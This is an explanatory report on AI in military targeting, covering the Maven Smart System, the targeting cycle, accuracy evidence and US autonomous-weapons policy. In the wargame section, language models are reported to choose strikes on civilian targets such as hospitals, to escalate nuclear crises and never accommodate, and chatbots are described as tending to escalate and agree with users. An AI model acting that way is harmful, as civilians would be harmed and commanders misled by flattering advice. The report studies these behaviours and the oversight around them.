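# Military AI: the gap between what systems can do and the procedures for using them

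## What are AI-enabled military systems, and what procedures govern them?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for jobs such as predicting when an engine will need repair, translating intercepted radio traffic and picking out vehicles in drone video. AI here means software that has learned statistical patterns from data, as opposed to software that only follows rules its programmers wrote. The use with the gravest consequences is targeting, which means choosing objects or people to act against, ranking them, and matching a weapon or another response to each.

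Militaries use two kinds of system in targeting. An AI decision-support system sorts data, proposes targets or recommends actions, while a person decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Written procedures, from treaties down to a unit's checklists, govern the people who use these systems. Many of these procedures are older than the software.

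### Support systems and autonomous weapons

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguishes the two kinds of system by what happens after the machine identifies a target. An autonomous weapon carries out a decision that people made earlier in general terms, such as "attack this type of radar in this area", by engaging whatever its sensors match to a stored profile. A decision-support system gives its output to a person, who decides about the particular target.

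Mistakes by autonomous weapons and decision-support systems therefore cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian lorry as a missile launcher attacks it unless something intervenes, so safety depends on the limits that people set beforehand (target types, area, duration) and on some means of stopping the weapon. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, nobody is hurt until a person believes the output and acts on it. Safety then depends on whether users can question, correct or ignore what they see.

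Neither autonomous weapons nor decision-support software began with AI. Some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes that decision-support software goes back to the 1970s. Early versions ran on hand-built decision trees. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed is also decision support, and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. With systems that learn from data, by contrast, users often cannot follow how an input led to an output.

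*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts AI decision support systems by what they produce. Descriptive systems, for instance, collect and label what is in hours of video. Predictive systems estimate where an enemy unit will move or how likely a man is to belong to an armed group. Prescriptive systems recommend a target or a weapon. One product can do all three. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which was in use in every US regional command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang keep the word "support" but warn that it assumes the software helps.

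Writers on both kinds of system describe the human as "in" or "on" the loop. A person in the loop has to approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can stop it. Nadibaidze and colleagues stress that neither position guarantees any particular quality of judgement. The two phrases also oversimplify targeting, which involves many people and often several linked systems. The officer who approves a strike may be looking at the output of software that somebody else ran hours earlier.

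### Why the line blurs

The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires without the operator. The same launcher, radar and software can therefore fall into either category, depending on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category often depends more on configuration, orders and command arrangements than on anything built into the machine.

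Wood and colleagues describe "last mile" autonomy, which Ukrainian firms have developed for drones to counter Russian jamming. A pilot steers the drone by radio, and if the link fails, the onboard software completes the attack. Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon may therefore depend on whether its link is jammed during a given flight.

The distinction between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon also depends on what the system is connected to. In some experimental programmes, a decision-support system feeds directly into fire control, so its output automatically points a weapon at the target. A system without that connection can still become what Blanchard and Bruun call a *de facto* autonomous weapon if operators quickly approve whatever it recommends without examining it, because the system then in effect selects the target even though a person still signs off.

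The terms for these systems are not settled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, opens with the complaint that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines decision-support systems as software that can "ingest, generate, share, and act upon information", which covers more than giving advice. How a system is classified can affect whether states must review its legality. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, must review the legality of every new weapon. This duty plainly covers autonomous weapons. It is much less clear whether it covers a program that only recommends targets, although the International Committee of the Red Cross argues for review where the program forms part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use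 their weapons.

### The targeting cycle

Military staffs are adding AI to a targeting process they already had. An analysis from Georgia Tech (2026) traces recent American operations in Venezuela and Iran to decades of trial and error in gathering intelligence, weighing options and assessing bomb damage, and treats those routines as the precondition for using AI across the targeting cycle. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the cycle into six phases. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) uses nearly the same phases, while SIPRI's comparison condenses them to four.

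1. Intent, objectives and guidance. The commander turns political direction into aims, and the operation plan records who may validate targets and who may approve attacks. AI has little part here so far. Blanchard and Bruun call its use at this level more an aspiration than a reality, though computer-assisted wargames may colour the aims indirectly.

2. Target development. Analysts study the adversary as a set of systems, such as its fuel supply, and work down to individual sites or people. Operations staff then validate each candidate: does it serve the commander's aims, is it lawful, are the sources credible? A valid target goes on a target list, with restrictions if necessary. Protected places go on a no-strike list. Software can search imagery and intercepts, nominate targets and rank them, for instance by flagging a person whose daily movements resemble those of known suspects. Much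 of the labour of targeting sits in this kind of work; Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of it.

3. Capabilities analysis. Staff work out which weapon or other means would have the desired effect and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. AI tools can suggest munitions and help with the estimate, for example by mapping the water and power networks around a target.

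4. Commander's decision. The commander approves a prioritised list, which is a formal order to engage, and can cancel an attack. Software has no formal role at this point, but much of what the commander reads may have passed through it.

5. Planning and execution. Air, land and sea units receive their orders, find the target again and strike. Decision-support tools can track a target or alert the staff when it reaches a certain place. Autonomous weapons belong to this phase alone.

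6. Assessment. Staff establish what the strike hit and with what effect, and recommend whether to strike again. Software can compare images from before and after, or help to draft reports.

In real operations, phases overlap and run backwards, and they can be shortened. NATO distinguishes deliberate targeting, which works from validated lists, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets that turn up or change during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours. An unexpected target may still need development, validation and ranking, with far less time for each.

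### The layers of procedure

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, stands above everything else. Three of its rules matter most for targeting:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
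- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians.

NATO reads "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available at the time. What a staff should have looked up can therefore be disputed when software could have retrieved it in seconds. States make the law of armed conflict through treaties, such as the 1977 Additional Protocol I, and through long-standing practice that becomes customary law. It binds states and individuals, who cannot pass their responsibility to a machine. New treaties take years to negotiate, often decades, and Additional Protocol I is still the main treaty on the conduct of attacks.

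Defence ministries write national policy for their own departments and forces, and it is subordinate to the law. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the US Directive 3000.09 of January 2023 with NATO's principles for responsible use and the British Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, which requires "appropriate human oversight". Ministers can change policy quickly. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy on 9 January 2026 requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Less than five months later, President Trump signed a further memorandum on AI in national security.

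Doctrine is a force's published guidance on how it conducts operations. In the United States, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, is responsible for it. Commanders in the joint commands and the services must follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. NATO doctrine needs the agreement of member states, which can record reservations. The United States has recorded several on targeting, including a refusal to have a gender adviser review targets before validation.

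The US military revises its targeting doctrine slowly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013) replaced an April 2007 edition and remained in force until September 2018, so each edition lasted more than five years. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, cites a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 that opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets.

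Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where, against whom and on whose authority military units may use force in a given operation. NATO governments approve them together in the North Atlantic Council for alliance operations, while a country's political leadership and senior command issue them for national ones. They bind everyone taking part, although a country may hold its own troops to stricter limits. Because they are orders, the issuing authority can amend them during an operation. This can be quick within one country's chain of command and slower when every ally has to consent.

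Standard operating procedures are the lowest layer. They are a unit's step-by-step instructions for routine tasks, such as which screen to check before forwarding a nomination and whose initials to obtain. The unit's commander issues them, they bind its members, and a new version can take effect the next morning as long as it is consistent with the layers above. Manuals of tactics, techniques and procedures, including one on dynamic targeting, form the layer between these and doctrine. The American services share the manuals, and ALSSA, the multi-service office that maintains them, schedules reviews every one to five years and can revise a manual early if something major changes.

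The level at which a procedure is set does not determine how quickly it can change. A minister can alter policy in a day and a unit can rewrite its checklist overnight, while the doctrine that should connect the policy to the checklist may be several years old.

### The capability-procedure gap

The capability-procedure gap is the difference between what a system can do in a mission and what written procedures cover or can control in practice. It takes two forms.

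One kind of gap arises when a tool does something that no rule covers. For example, a headquarters might use software to label vehicles in drone video. An update then adds a function that ranks the vehicles by how likely each is to be carrying a commander. The unit's instructions specify who may nominate a target and who validates it, but not the order in which analysts review candidates. The analysts start at the top of the list and rarely reach the bottom. The ranking now strongly influences which vehicles anyone considers, although no one has broken a rule or decided that it should.

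In the other form, a rule requires a check that the staff cannot carry out or the machine cannot support. Suppose an analyst must compare every proposed target with recent imagery, which takes 40 minutes. Two analysts on a twelve-hour shift can check 36 targets, which was ample when their cell received ten proposals a day. If new software sends 200 per shift under the same rule, either 164 proposals wait or the analysts sign for checks they have not really made. The display can also prevent the check. If it omits the date of an image, the analyst cannot tell from that screen whether the image is recent. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported this kind of worry from a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

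When a system is used in a way its procedures did not foresee, somebody has to notice and write a rule for that use. If a rule already requires a check that nobody can perform, the force has to add staff, slow the flow of proposals or change the tool, because repeating the rule more firmly will not help.

### Failure and malfunction

A failure is any wrong result that people, data and machine produce together, whatever the cause. A malfunction is a failure that originates in the AI component rather than in stale input data or human misuse.

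A missile could hit a warehouse where displaced families are sheltering for several reasons. The model may have misidentified the building in a clear, recent image. It may have correctly identified an ammunition store, but from a two-year-old image. Or it may have marked the site as doubtful, and a tired officer approved the strike anyway. All three are failures, but only the first is a malfunction. Because the outcome on the ground is the same in each case, counting bad strikes is a poor way to measure how well the model works.

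Who has to fix an error, and how, depends on its cause. If the model misread a picture, developers need to retrain or withdraw it urgently, because every headquarters running the same version may be open to the same error. If the picture was old, the way data reach the system needs repair. If an officer approved the output too hastily, the problem may lie in training, staffing or the procedure itself. Investigators who blame every error on the software, or every error on the officer, will leave other causes uncorrected, such as old pictures in the database or a defective model in service.

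It can be hard to tell the causes apart. Blanchard and Bruun warn that AI can go wrong in ways that users can barely perceive, and that sometimes become clear only after serious harm. They also point out that some risks come from design choices rather than technical limitations or human error. For example, a decision-support system is meant to filter data because its users could not cope with all of it, but the data its designers chose to exclude as clutter may turn out to be evidence that civilians were present.

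## What do these systems do in operations, and how well?

The Maven Smart System, which the American military used in its 2026 air and missile campaign against Iran, has the fullest public record of any decision-support system. Officials have said a good deal about how fast it works and how many targets it has helped to strike, but very little about how often its output is right. Other forces have comparable software. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) mentions Israel's Gospel and Lavender and Ukraine's Delta.

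### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically, because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan were filming more than analysts could watch. Google was an early contractor but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main partner. Project Maven is still the name of the whole programme, and the Maven Smart System is the software platform Palantir built for it. Most of what outsiders know about the platform comes from two sources. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. The other source is the reporting of Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who published a book on the project in 2026.

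In 2024 Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources, including drone and satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. People in the industry told CSIS that the number of sources has since grown significantly. Before Maven, staff consulted these sources on separate terminals, sometimes carrying printouts between them. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project in its early years, estimated that people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

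Computer-vision models then search the images. Developers train such a model on thousands of pictures in which people have labelled the tanks, lorries or launchers, and the model learns which patterns of pixels go with which label. When it finds a match in a live feed, a yellow box appears around the object on screen, and an analyst is supposed to confirm or correct the label. Small design choices matter a good deal. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that early versions in Somalia checked each video frame separately, so the marks flickered as the model found an object in one frame and missed it in the next. Analysts found this so distracting that they stopped using the software. The team also had to choose between an outline and a solid blob, which might cover something a person was carrying on their shoulder, such as a weapon.

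Detections appear on a shared digital map with their coordinates. Central Command calls them "points of interest" before anyone decides to target them. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson described how staff build a target from such a point by adding its location, elevation and description. The Target Workbench tool helps them pair the target with a weapon and decide the order of attack. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user picks a detected target and compares nearby aircraft or launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm can propose and rank these options. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result through the same sensors.

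The newest layer is a large language model, software that is trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents. Palantir connects it to the map and the data, so a user can ask about the battlefield in ordinary English, search uploaded documents or request possible courses of action. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. The model in use at the start of the Iran war was Claude, made by Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

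Accounts of what Claude did there differ. The Washington Post's sources, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026), said that Maven "powered by Claude" suggested hundreds of targets during planning, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Claude is an add-on that helps the other components work together and does not itself recommend targets. Both could be true, since the Post's sources were describing two products used together. This reading fits Manson's account in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the language models do not find targets in images but speed up the steps that lead to a decision. Because of this uncertainty, if a target had the wrong coordinates or was wrongly ranked at the top of the list, an outsider could not tell which component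 was likely at fault.

The language model may also change while the interface stays the same. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. A headquarters that receives a different model could keep its written instructions, but its staff would have to learn what mistakes the new model typically makes.

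With these layers in place, people make fewer of the decisions than before. Manson, drawing on her reporting in 2023 and 2024, told Hendrix that the system's developers counted six points in the decision cycle where a human had a role. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

### Speed and volume in the campaign against Iran

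The campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the total had passed 5,500. The Pentagon later counted 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or roughly a third of the first day's total.

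Officials credit AI for part of this. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that the military used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Cooper said that AI tools could cut processes that once took hours or even days to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not identify the systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

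Cooper also did not say which processes he meant. Searching a day's imagery for launchers or listing every aircraft within range of a target could plausibly shrink to seconds. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the lead time for planning and coordinating aircraft and crews in the joint air tasking cycle at 72 hours, and they propose AI there as a future improvement. Cooper's figure is therefore best read as a claim about particular staff tasks, not about the whole path from first detection to strike.

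It is also hard to tell how much of the volume is due to AI. A thousand strikes in a day require not only a thousand targets but enough aircraft, missiles and crews within range. Before the war, the United States had assembled these forces and planners had been drawing up targets. Manson, who is confident that Central Command used Maven, still said that the first-day figure "doesn't have to be because of AI". The published totals do not separate targets that the software found from those already in military databases.

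The clearest evidence that these systems save labour comes from exercises. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the Maven Smart System in August 2020, and the first test did not go especially well. By the 2023–2024 round of its Scarlet Dragon exercises, about 20 people using the system could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. A gain this large is hard to dismiss, but machine learning does not account for all of it. The comparison is between an exercise and a real war, and networks and sensors also improved in the twenty years between them.

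The corps aimed for a higher rate, which Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* gives as 1,000 targets an hour. If a 20-person cell worked at that pace, each member would handle 50 targets an hour, or one every 72 seconds. That might be enough time to confirm that a yellow box surrounds a lorry, but it is too short to find out who owns the lorry.

Speed gets so much attention partly because it is easy to measure. Software can log when a detection arrived and when an order went out, but someone has to investigate to find out what the weapon hit. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, writes for the Modern War Institute that existing research has found time to be the most compelling measure of AI's effectiveness in targeting. An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a further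 fivefold gain, but these figures don't measure whether the extra targets are correct.

The Pentagon has already committed itself to the Maven Smart System. On 9 March 2026, ten days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. He said the status would provide "stable funding and resourcing", according to Bloomberg Government. About 50,000 people used the system in January. By late September the number had passed 100,000, a senior official said at a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The department's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform.

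### How accurate is the software?

"Accuracy" can mean several things in targeting. A model can correctly detect an object, classify it as a vehicle, and identify the vehicle as a missile launcher, while the staff are still wrong about whose it is or who is standing next to it. Nearly all the published percentages measure how well models recognize objects in images. A good score on that is necessary for a lawful strike on a target the software found, but far from sufficient.

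Even for object recognition, a single percentage can mislead. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. The software finds 90 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 5 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers, so it flags 18 real launchers and 49 other vehicles. It has classified about 95 per cent of the vehicles correctly, yet almost three in four of those it flags are not launchers. The share of false alarms rises as targets become rarer, so an accuracy figure means little to a commander without the number of false alarms.

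The early models were poor. Their developers had started from commercial software that could recognise wedding cakes and bridal veils, and on drone video the models mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. Claims of rapid improvement followed. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a press report that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began.

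The best-known comparison with humans comes from Pentagon figures published in 2024. Maven's rate of correct identification was about 60 per cent, falling below 30 per cent in bad conditions, while human analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps reached 84 per cent. These figures describe models at least two years old, and CSIS reports that by all accounts the system's performance has improved dramatically since the corps' 2023–2024 exercises, but it gives no newer accuracy figure. CSIS also concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the productivity figures it cites cannot establish that.

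Evidence published since 2024 mostly explains why the numbers vary so much. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This drop in accuracy, called drift, happens when conditions differ from those in a model's training images, even though the software has not changed. The remedy is new data, but training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, which a force may not have for a country where it has not yet fought.

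When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American targeting cell supporting Ukraine found that its models were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. They also performed poorly on Russian tanks with their turrets blown off. Staff gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of vehicles heading for Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the models overnight. The software then began to detect objects, which the Americans passed to Ukrainian forces as points of interest, sometimes within seconds. Retraining improved the models, but it depended on a large, slow and visible column of the kind of vehicle they needed to be trained on.

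Models have more trouble recognising vehicles that a defender has hidden. Netting, branches and paint change the outline and colours that a model has learned to associate with a tank. A missing turret does too, but an enemy camouflages a tank on purpose and can change the disguise once the model has learned it. Drones make the task harder still, because the software has to run on board when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Manson told Bateman that American efforts to put automatic target recognition on drones had not succeeded by early 2026. In tests at sea, models sometimes recognised Chinese destroyers, but spray on the lens could make them lose track of a vessel. Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the American missile strike on a school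 in Minab on the first day of the Iran war.

### Has it made strikes more accurate?

The important question for civilians is whether forces with the software hit fewer wrong targets than forces without it, and individual cases support both answers. Manson describes a case in which the AI quickly spotted a farmer crossing a field that American forces were about to strike. The human operators took about 40 seconds to notice him but called off the strike in time.

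The opposite case occurred in the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack on it. The blast killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was in treating it as an enemy vehicle, which better object detection would not have prevented.

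Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and reports that civilian deaths rose after its introduction. The rise is weak evidence that Maven increased harm, because deaths can also rise with more strikes, looser rules or a different kind of fighting, all of which can change in the same months as the software. *Maven's dawn* (2026), the longer version of the investigation on the website of Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, reports that the number of strikes in which Maven's algorithms played a part is classified. Without that number, nobody outside the military can settle the question by comparing strikes that used the software with strikes that did not.

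Defenders of the system can fairly reply that humans have a bad record too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Software with a modest error rate could still be an improvement on exhausted analysts. But a force that halves its error rate and strikes ten times as many targets makes five times as many errors. Among 13,000 targets, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean 130 mistaken strikes.

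### Language models in simulated wars

Language models are also hard to evaluate because their advice often has no single correct answer to score it against. Researchers have instead put them in simulated conflicts and recorded their choices. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1.

In each simulation, one model played all six fictional nations in an air war lasting 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, from diplomatic messages to strikes. Five of the strike options named military targets, five named "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or power station, and five named civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target an expected death toll based on three real attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential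 city. Each of the three models played 30 simulations, ten each in versions set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

All three models attacked civilian targets. LLaMA 3.1 did so most often, averaging 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically significant. The share of simulations with at least one civilian strike ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent across the models. The average expected death toll per dual-use or civilian strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The region had no detectable effect on the number of civilian strikes.

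These results are worrying for software that might draft courses of action, but they need context. With six nations, 14 turns and three actions each, a simulation contains up to 252 choices, so even LLaMA chose civilian targets less than 2 per cent of the time. The models were also playing heads of state, with a menu that explicitly offered a strike on a hospital. In a targeting cell, by contrast, nobody proposes a hospital by name, and the danger is that the staff do not know the building is one. Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The benchmark clearly shows that the choice of model matters, which is directly relevant to a platform whose language model can be replaced.

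Researchers have tested later models, but mostly on other questions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, full-scale nuclear attacks occurred but were rare, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests leading commercial models in military scenarios for blind spots about international law, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation, proliferation and arms control. Payne's scenarios and choices differ from Drinkall's, so we cannot tell from comparing their results whether newer models are more or less likely to strike civilians.

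Tests of public models also don't capture what the Pentagon adds to its own. Manson reports that some officials know chatbots tend to escalate and to agree with the user, so they have added prompt instructions that make the model check whether its advice would escalate a conflict. She was told that this limits such errors rather well, but she thought it needed continual testing.

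## What do policy and law require of the human user?

The law of armed conflict requires anyone who plans or approves an attack to verify the target and limit harm to civilians, whatever software they use. American policy adds rules for weapons with autonomous functions, but most of these rules cover how the Pentagon builds, tests and approves a weapon. They do not require a person to approve each target, and they largely leave out software that only recommends targets. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the rules, and committees in Congress took up bills that would extend them to decision-support software.

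### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced a first edition from 2012. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the new text, called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced at the time, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 edition drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

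The definitions depend on whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, so a missile that homes in on the column its operator chose is semi-autonomous. A model of tank does not count, so a missile sent to look for any tank of that model in a valley is autonomous.

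In a case Tan describes, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, the definitions do not make clear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's design must let its users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they apply force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and according to Tan, the United States explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. For example, a ship under attack by a salvo of missiles may have only seconds to respond, so its crew exercises judgement mainly by deciding when to switch on the automatic defences.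 If someone had to approve every interception, the ship could be sunk. But the vagueness also means that an officer cannot learn from the directive whether 30 seconds is long enough to consider a target, and an investigator will struggle to show afterwards that it was too short.

The requirement also covers weapon design. The directive requires less of the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon. They must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do and how to use it. Regional commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing, training and approval, so a commander could breach the directive by sending a weapon tested only in open desert into a city.

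The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators. It must distinguish the operator's actions from the system's, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. After the weapon is fielded, the service that owns it must watch for changes in its design or operating environment that require more tests. The service must also show that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

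Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. At the second review, the officials check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that training and doctrine are available, and that somebody is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and how people use the system.

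The directive requires a new review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, but it gives no measure of a substantial difference. This matters because engineers can retrain some software overnight, as they did for Ukraine in 2022. Retraining may change which objects a program recognises without altering the program's structure.

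Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks by engaging objects such as missiles
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

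In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review altogether.

### Why most decision support falls outside the directive

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Maven Smart System does not fire weapons, so a targeting cell can use it to find and rank 200 buildings without meeting the directive's requirements on interfaces, testing or review. Those requirements would apply to a new armed autonomous drone.

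The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets", which is close to what Maven does, but only as functions of a weapon system. A lawyer could argue that Maven, the network and the missile together form one weapon system, in which case the rules on design and testing would apply to all of it. Senior review would still not be required, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt as long as an operator selects the target.

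CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to treat the AI-enabled kill chain, meaning the software that links sensors to target selection and strikes, as a weapon system. This would close the gap in senior review, since bad targeting advice can do the same damage as a faulty missile seeker. It would also require someone to decide where a kill chain begins. A program that stores satellite images and one that recommends targets may run on the same platform, but the case for senior review is much stronger for the one that recommends targets.

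The directive lists human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the possible causes of failure, so its drafters did not assume that the human user is a reliable check on a weapon. There is little reason to assume that the person who approves a strike is a reliable check on decision support software either, which weakens the case for leaving that software out of the directive.

Some rules do apply to decision support. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI require personnel to exercise appropriate judgement and care, and require systems to have well-defined uses and to undergo testing throughout their service lives. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 also required the department to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. These rules are broad. A framework for assessing a model can show whether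 it performs well enough to buy, but an analyst using the model needs to know which of its outputs require a second source.

### The revision that President Trump ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. It may have issued one internally, but the 2023 edition remains the latest public text.

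The memorandum does indicate that the White House wants the new version to speed up the adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. Testing remains compulsory. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support, and it makes commanders accountable mainly for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties.

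The same document rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and its associated guidance. That guidance barred agencies from using AI decision-support tools to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless trained staff oversaw the estimate and the agency had rigorously tested the tool. The ethical principles and the law of war still apply, but the specific rule on casualty estimates, which are among the most sensitive outputs in targeting, no longer does.

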